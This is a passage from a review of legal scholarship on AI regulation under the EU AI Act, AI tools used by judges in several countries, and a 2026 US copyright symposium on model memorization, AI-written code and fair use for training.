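The bans and the rules for general-purpose models therefore apply in December 2026. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties of the software company and the employer began in August 2026, but the proposed amendment could delay them until as late as December 2027. It would also remove the duty to register a system that its provider has declared not to be high-risk.

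### General-purpose models and standards

The Commission drafted the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT. The Act's scheme depends on what a system is for, which does not work for a model that can write code, answer medical questions and rank applicants. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office enforces directly. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the ranking software runs on such a model, the model's maker has these duties, and the software company still has its own.

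The Act places stricter duties on makers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold ten times higher. Kaminski and Selbst cite the research group Epoch AI, which in 2025 counted about 20 models above the European threshold and one above the American.

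Many of the Act's requirements are vague. A hiring system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", for example, but the Act gives no figure. The Commission has asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed standards. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and soft standards inside. A standards committee could end up deciding how large a gap between groups of applicants is acceptable.

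These standards are less private than those Mueller and Yoo recommend, because the Commission can reject them and write its own specifications, and the EU's highest court held in 2024 that such standards form part of EU law. But the Commission faces political pressure. More than a thousand participants helped draft its code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show compliance. Kaminski and Selbst cite a report that the model companies had privileged access to the latest text. Several American companies still said they would not sign, and the Commission approved the code in August 2025.

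Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the AI Act will spread around the world as European data protection law did. Data protection had decades of support in the member states, while the Act took three years to draft. Data protection law also gives other governments a reason to copy it by restricting transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and the Act has no such mechanism.

### Generative AI in the courts

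The AI Act lists some uses of AI by judges as high-risk, and Brazil has adopted similarly structured rules for its own courts. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares Brazil with China and the United States. Isabela Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped draft the Brazilian rules, Niyati Narang was one of the symposium's student editors, and Colleen Chien co-directs BCLT. The article surveys existing material and includes no experiments or original data collection. The part on Brazil draws on Ferrari's experience, while the parts on China and the United States rely on public documents and secondary literature. The article notes this imbalance.

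Brazil's courts had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023. The average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or about 8.6 per working day. Almost all new cases are electronic, so the courts have plenty of data to build their own tools. In Rio de Janeiro, a state court's assistant called ASSIS drafts decisions from the case file. The Supreme Court's MARIA drafts summaries of opinions, which the justices can edit. Many judges have also started using ChatGPT and similar products, often on personal subscriptions.

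The National Council of Justice, which oversees almost all of Brazil's courts, responded in March 2025 with Resolution 615. It sorts judicial AI into risk classes, requires courts to audit high-risk systems and puts every tool in a national register. Courts may not use AI to predict crime from someone's personality. Judges may ask a model for a draft, but they must review the draft and may not ask the model who should win.

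It's hard to see how judges can follow this last rule, because a draft decision normally includes a result. At 8.6 decisions per eight-hour day, judges have less than an hour for each, even without hearings or procedural motions. Ferrari and colleagues do not report how often judges change the result or reasoning in a draft, which would help show whether judges really review the drafts.

China has put more pressure on judges to agree with the software. Its "same-type case" systems find earlier judgments, suggest outcomes and draft new judgments. Ferrari and colleagues cite research on FaXin, a national legal model introduced in 2024, which alerts supervisors when a judge departs from its recommendation. The record of these departures counts in the judge's performance review. Litigants see the judgment but not the recommendation behind it. If judges conform and their decisions become training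 data, the model will learn from its own advice. This may reduce arbitrary differences between judges, but it can also repeat an error across the whole system.

American courts have been more cautious, partly because of the dispute over risk assessment tools such as COMPAS. Lawyers have also filed many documents with "hallucinations", plausible but invented content such as nonexistent cases. A database kept by Damien Charlotin listed more than 600 American decisions dealing with such content by the end of January 2026. A Georgia appeals court found that a trial court had also relied on nonexistent cases, and two federal judges admitted in October 2025 that AI had contributed to inaccurate orders.

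Some judges have used language models to interpret words. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked several models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. In a later case he asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained" ten times each. The answers varied, but he still thought the models could help show what words ordinarily mean. Judges in Washington, D.C. were more sceptical in a case about a dog left in a hot car, where they discussed whether ChatGPT's answers reveal what is common knowledge.

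The most promising American example is a less ambitious tool that Los Angeles Superior Court is working on with Stanford researchers. It checks default judgments, which a court can enter when a defendant does not respond. Early results suggest that AI may find errors in up to 10% of cases, compared with 1% for human reviewers. In an eviction case, a tenant could lose their home because of such an error. The tool leaves the decision to the court, but someone still has to check that the errors it flags are real.

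Other figures in the article are weaker evidence. The claim that AI can cut case-processing time by more than half comes from IBM, which sells such systems. A Miami court reported 94% fewer live chats after it introduced a chatbot, but people may have given up on getting human help.

Ferrari and colleagues recommend training for judges, links from AI output to checkable sources, and human review before any output enters a decision. They also describe guidance from the National Center for State Courts, which advises courts to write an internal policy and begin with a few low-risk tasks. New York's policy of October 2025 limits the state's courts to approved AI products and forbids judges to use them for decisions they have an ethical duty to make themselves.

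The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to essentially the same standard as expert testimony. The public comment period closed on 16 February 2026. The rule would apply to the evidence parties submit and would not regulate a judge's own use of AI. Individual courts have also written their own rules on AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray had collected 396 standing orders, local rules and decisions by the end of January 2026.

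*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment in Pakistan that randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first received an AI assistant, also called JudgeGPT, and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it. This supports the case for practical training in a way that a survey could not, although wider use does not by itself mean better judgments.

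### Students and university technology

*Students, Power, and Technology*, by Mona Sloane, Ella Duus and Bertrall Ross, uses a case study of AI in classrooms to examine how digital technology has become part of social infrastructure. According to Rehmet and Joulaee, it warns that technology has spread across campuses while students have become less involved in running their universities. It proposes student technology councils to advise teachers and administrators, so that students become "co-governors".

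A case study can show how a tool enters a classroom and who chose it. That evidence helps support consulting students, who know things that a purchasing office may not, such as whether a plagiarism detector wrongly flags work by people writing in a second language. But two trends happening at the same time are not enough to justify the proposal. Students may have withdrawn from university politics because they have paid jobs or because earlier councils achieved little, and a new council would not solve either problem.

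An advisory council also can't deliver everything the proposal aims for, because a university can reject its advice and sign a software contract anyway. Real co-government would require some formal power, such as a vote on major purchases or a right to written reasons when the university rejects the council's advice. Students may also leave before a contract ends. A trial could compare departments with and without councils and record whether the councils changed any purchase or classroom rule.

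### Liability and severe risks

In their foreword, Rehmet and Joulaee write that the issue examines how to govern "frontier AI technologies", a term for the most advanced systems, but most of the issue is about more ordinary uses, such as hiring and public benefits. Kaminski and Selbst spend about four of their more than fifty pages on general-purpose models. They explain which models count as a systemic risk and what the providers must do, but not which disasters the rules are supposed to prevent. Mulligan and Bamberger come closer to discussing such disasters when they cover the AI Safety Institute's testing agreements and the debate over open model weights, weapons and cyberattacks, but they use these mainly as examples of good policymaking. Ferrari and colleagues' country studies do not deal with such risks. The remaining articles are mainly about federal agencies' own systems, private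 standards and universities.

Civil liability (who must compensate people for harm) gets even less attention. Ferrari and colleagues' country studies do not cover it, and Kaminski and Selbst discuss it in about a paragraph. They report that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. They also say, mistakenly, that the EU has no harmonised product liability law to support the Act. The EU has had a directive on liability for defective products since 1985, and in 2024 it adopted a replacement, Directive 2024/2853, which expressly covers software, including AI. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They allow people to claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Discrimination alone is not enough for a claim, so the rules would not help an applicant whom the ranking software had unfairly rejected.

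## The 2026 symposium on copyright and its debate about AI

The 29th spring symposium, on 16 and 17 April 2026, covered the origins, evolution and possible futures of the Copyright Act of 1976, the main US copyright statute. BCLT held it jointly with Columbia Law School's Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts. The Kernochan Center (2026) hosted the second half in New York in October, and the essays from that meeting will appear in a Columbia journal. AI took up much of the Berkeley panels on software and on new technologies, though it was not the theme there.

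Rebecca Tushnet, who also covered the 27th symposium, posted notes about the panels on her blog. She mostly paraphrases the speakers and adds her own comments in square brackets. She also spoke on the new technologies panel, so she had her own position in the debate. According to the Kernochan Center, BCLT's website has videos and transcripts of each session.

The first panel was about how the Act was written. In Tushnet's *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium* (2026), Jessica Litman of the University of Michigan describes years of bargaining among interest groups, who assumed that computers would remain niche devices for scientists and students. Litman also remarks that the meaning of "copy" has changed between 1966 and 2026. The word's meaning may now determine whether many AI models are legal.

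### When a model counts as a copy

A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, presented work he had done with Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. According to Tushnet's *Panel 5* (2026), he asked whether a model's weights are a "copy" of a copyrighted text that the model might or might not reproduce. If they are, anyone who downloads the weights is copying the text, even if nobody ever asks the model for it, and a court could order the model destroyed, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs. If they are not, the copyright owner can object only to the training and to particular outputs.

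A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's weights give every possible next token a probability, and a separate decoding rule picks one. Some rules always produce the same text from the same prompt, while others draw tokens at random, so the text varies. A model has memorized a passage from its training data when its weights make the passage so probable that the model tends to reproduce it. Researchers call retrieving the passage from the model "extraction".

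The measurements come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. The researchers took a stretch of 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters, which produced about 27,000 stretches for *The Great Gatsby*.

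The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will get 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one draw in 1,000. To reach that threshold over 50 tokens, a model must give the correct token a chance of about 87% on average, which almost never happens with text it has not memorized.

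If a passage has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 draws is about 63%, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes roughly 3,000 draws to raise the chance of seeing it to 95%. A plaintiff's expert who can leave a computer running will therefore probably see the passage, even though someone who asks once almost certainly won't.

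Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, which had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. When given a few words from the start of the first chapter and decoded without randomness, it produced almost all of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book. The same approach failed with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who is one of the authors suing Meta, even though the model had trained on it. Such differences make it hard for one group of authors to sue on behalf of all, because each book needs its own evidence.

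Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, consider how the law should treat this. Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. A compressed photograph qualifies because the same file always gives the same picture. Microsoft Word contains every letter needed for *Harry Potter* but is not a copy of the book, because the user would have to type in the whole book to get it out. The closest precedents on unpredictability concern video games, whose images vary with the player, and a Chicago garden that a federal appeals court found too changeable to be fixed.

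Lemley and Cooper expect courts to ask how easily the text can be extracted from the model. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter* and does not contain one of *Sandman Slim*. A book that the model produces only once in 1,000 attempts is harder to classify, because if the model stores that version, it is hard to say why it does not also store the other 999 outputs, most of which nobody has written. At the symposium, Cooper said this would mean more stored copies than there are atoms in the universe. He was not entirely happy with his own conclusion, and the article calls the likely result "unsatisfying as a policy matter".

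The test is sensible for the extreme cases, but how easily a text can be extracted depends on the extraction method as well as the model. Lemley and Cooper report that a passage random sampling produces once in 1,000 tries will often come out nearly word for word on the first try if the decoding rule searches for the most probable sequence. The same weights could therefore fail the test one year and meet it the next because someone had published a better search method. A company releasing a model could hardly know whether it was distributing copies of novels. Courts would need to decide which methods count, and whether to assume an ordinary user or an expert who already has the book and can prompt the model with its opening lines.

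The article discloses that Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases over AI, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. The findings do not obviously favour his former clients, since the most damaging example is a Meta model. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), he was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one on request.

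Courts in Europe have disagreed about whether an AI model can be a copy of works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The cases involved different laws, models and evidence. American judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a "derivative work" of everything it trained on, but according to Lemley and Cooper they have not decided whether a model that has memorized a particular book is a copy of it.

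Tushnet's *Panel 3* (2026) includes a discussion of *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court had just made it harder to hold a company liable for infringement by its customers. To be liable, the company must have encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Laura Heymann of William & Mary Law School pointed out that the ruling does not help courts decide who the direct infringer is when an AI system produces the copy. *Cox* may protect the AI company if the direct infringer is the user who typed the prompt, but it does not matter if the direct infringer is the company itself.

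### Open-source licences and code written by AI

Memorization raises the question of whether a model contains too much of other people's copyrighted work. Software developers who use AI may have a different problem, because US copyright law protects only what a human has created and may not cover the code that AI writes for them. The Copyright Office asks applicants to identify and disclaim the parts of a work that AI generated.

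Clark Asay of Brigham Young University explained at the symposium why this matters for open-source software, which anyone may use and change under the terms of a licence. Some licences only require credit to the authors. Others, called "copyleft" licences, require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The authors can enforce these conditions because breaking them infringes their copyright. If an AI agent wrote the code and nobody owns a copyright in it, a company could put it in a closed-source product and ignore the licence.

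Most projects will mix human and AI-generated work, so a court would have to work out which parts people wrote. Human choices about what to keep and how to arrange it can also receive some protection. According to Stanford Law School, Paul Goldstein argued at Stanford's conference on the Act two weeks earlier that any protection should be very narrow when a person mainly frames and directs the work. A narrow copyright might stop someone from copying a whole program but not a useful part of it.

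Asay also described a more immediate problem, which is that AI agents are sending open-source projects so many contributions without human review that some projects cannot cope and have begun to close themselves off. He thought companies might rely more on trade secrets and possibly patents. But developers also want to influence the software that AI systems run on, and sharing code is a good way to do that, so at least part of that software should stay open.

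When Pamela Samuelson of Berkeley asked about the disclosure rule, Asay called it unworkable and predicted that many developers would put a licence on the code and leave the problem to somebody else. Robert Brauneis of George Washington University replied that the form is not onerous, because applicants do not have to list which lines came from AI. Asay accepted that this might be true but thought programmers' beliefs about copyright affect their behaviour more than registration details do. This seems right for everyday practice, but a licence that everyone follows out of habit gives little protection once a large company has a reason to challenge it in court.

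Jule Sigall, formerly of Microsoft, doubted that copyright would matter much to the software business in any case. Copyright was important in the 1980s, when companies sold programs in boxes, but they have since come to depend more on subscriptions and control of their own servers. On his slide, he listed copyright's importance to executives in the 2020s as "None?"

### Copying books to train models

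Lemley and Cooper count more than 100 pending copyright suits over generative AI. Most of the lawsuits are about training. Developers copy books, articles and pictures to train a model, usually without asking. Their main defence is fair use, which judges decide case by case under section 107 of the Copyright Act. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the work's market. A use with a new purpose or character counts as "transformative", which weighs in its favour.

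Matthew Sag of Emory University argued that AI training is usually fair use because it is "nonexpressive". His argument, as described in Tushnet's *Panel 6* (2026), starts with the printing press. Copyright lets an author charge for copies because copies are how the work reaches readers. Search engines, plagiarism detectors and AI developers also copy whole works, but normally no person reads those copies. If the author's expression never reaches a new audience, Sag sees no reason to treat the copying as infringement. He first developed the argument for older technologies, and he acknowledged that generative AI changes the politics because its outputs can compete with human work.

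The memorization results limit this argument. If a model can reproduce *Harry Potter*, it may well deliver the author's expression to a reader, so its developer cannot rely on the claim that nobody will read the copy. The argument is much stronger for *Sandman Slim*. Competition is a separate problem, because a model can take readers away from novelists without repeating any of their sentences. Copyright has never protected authors from rivals who learned from their books, but earlier rivals could not produce as much text as cheaply.

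Sag wants Congress to amend section 107 to recognize that copying is "highly transformative" when it extracts unprotected information or makes nonexpressive computation possible. Judges would still weigh the other factors, so a developer could still lose. Litman suggested moving away from fair use and avoiding the word "transformative", which she thought would attract unnecessary political and emotional opposition. A separate exception could also be more predictable than an instruction to judges about one factor. But Congress would have to define its limits, including what happens when a model memorizes a book, and interest groups would bargain over the wording as they did before 1976.

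The alternative is to make AI companies pay. Sag objects that training data comes from everyone who has ever posted online, as well as from professional authors, and that nobody can trace how much any one work contributed to a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI companies paid $10 billion a year and four billion people had a claim. Each would get $2.50, but if finding and paying each person cost $3, nothing would be left. Large publishers can already negotiate for themselves. If the aim is redistribution, Sag would prefer an open tax on AI companies, with the money going to good causes.

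Daniel Gervais of Vanderbilt University, who spoke before Sag on the same panel, was more hopeful about licensing because of its history. Copyright owners have often faced uses too numerous to license one at a time, and institutions have developed to handle them. Music societies such as ASCAP sell a single licence covering the songs of all their members. When streaming services could not find the owners of many songs, Congress created a blanket licence in 2018, with a central administrator and a database for matching songs to owners. Gervais conceded that each adaptation was slow and imperfect, and that AI is the hardest test so far because of its scale, speed and international reach.

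One of his examples shows that licensing depends heavily on the courts. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses photocopying, had only modest success until 1994, when a federal appeals court held that the oil company Texaco's systematic copying of journal articles was not fair use. The ruling gave companies a reason to buy licences. If judges decide that AI training is fair use, most developers will have little reason to buy them.

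Some developers do pay, but Sag thought that most current deals cover something other than permission to train, such as fresh access to a website or the right to look up articles while answering a question. Reddit, for example, charges $60 million a year for access to posts in which it does not own the copyright. He hoped that judges would not treat such deals as proof of a market for training licences. One publication's editor had said that he signed a deal partly to show that such a market exists, which could help copyright owners argue that unlicensed training harms that market.

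The experience of small authors supports Sag's arithmetic, though not necessarily his conclusion. According to Tushnet's *Panel 2* (2026), Peter DiCola of Northwestern University complained that Spotify pays no royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the past 12 months. Jennifer Urban of Berkeley reported that five countries with central licensing for works whose owners cannot be found had issued fewer than 1,000 licences in total by 2015. Licensing therefore seems workable for newspapers, music and successful books, but not for the mass of ordinary writing online. A law could require payment for the first group and permit copying of the second, but the payments would then go to the people who already have the most bargaining power.

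Tushnet, who teaches at Harvard, spoke for authors who do not want to be paid for AI training. She helped found the Organization for Transformative Works, whose Archive of Our Own hosts more than 17 million works by fans, mostly stories using characters from existing books and shows. When Urban asked how payment would affect these authors, Tushnet compared it to a guest offering to pay after dinner at her house. She said there is nothing wrong with restaurants, but that was not the relationship she was seeking. Her answer is a good objection to treating payment as a complete remedy, but it leaves open whether fan authors should be able to refuse to have their work used for training, which would matter more to some of them than being paid.

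### The court decisions

Sag relied on two June 2025 decisions by federal trial judges in San Francisco. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training language models on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. A few months later, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge also ruled for the developer, but emphasised that the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, so authors with better evidence could win a similar case.

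In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, by contrast, a trial judge in Delaware rejected a fair use defence in February 2025. Ross had trained a legal research tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The judge ruled against Ross mainly because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. The tool was a search product rather than a generative model, so the case is an imperfect guide to disputes about chatbots.

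Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring states. The court was still considering the case at the time of the symposium, and Sag thought a ruling against Ross might rest on narrow grounds about the market. Lemley and Cooper's article, which cites case trackers as they stood on 29 August 2026, refers only to the trial judge's decision. A Third Circuit ruling would not bind the courts in California, where many AI companies are based, but it would carry more weight there than a trial judge's opinion.

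### Volume 41, issue 4

BTLJ posted the symposium issue on 16 November 2026, seven months after the meeting. It opens with a foreword by Molly Van Houweling of Berkeley, "Fifty Years of Futureproofing", followed by Shira Perlmutter's "The Copyright Act at 50: Evolution and Impact" and an article on the Act from a judge's perspective. Lemley and Cooper's article on memorization appears to belong to the same issue and addresses AI more directly than any other article in it.

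The issue also seems to draw on Stanford's conference of 3 April. Perlmutter gave a talk at Stanford with the same title as her article and spoke at Berkeley two weeks later. She had also spoken about new technologies at the 27th symposium. Lemley and Cooper thank participants at both the Stanford and Berkeley meetings. In Tushnet's *Commemorating 50 Years of the 1976 Copyright Act* (2026), Perlmutter says that the Act's structure is sound, even with AI, and credits fair use with much of the Act's flexibility. She has no detailed plan for licensing AI training but thinks it is possible, starting with valuable works whose owners are organised. She adds that Congress might later base a statutory scheme on what had worked in private deals.
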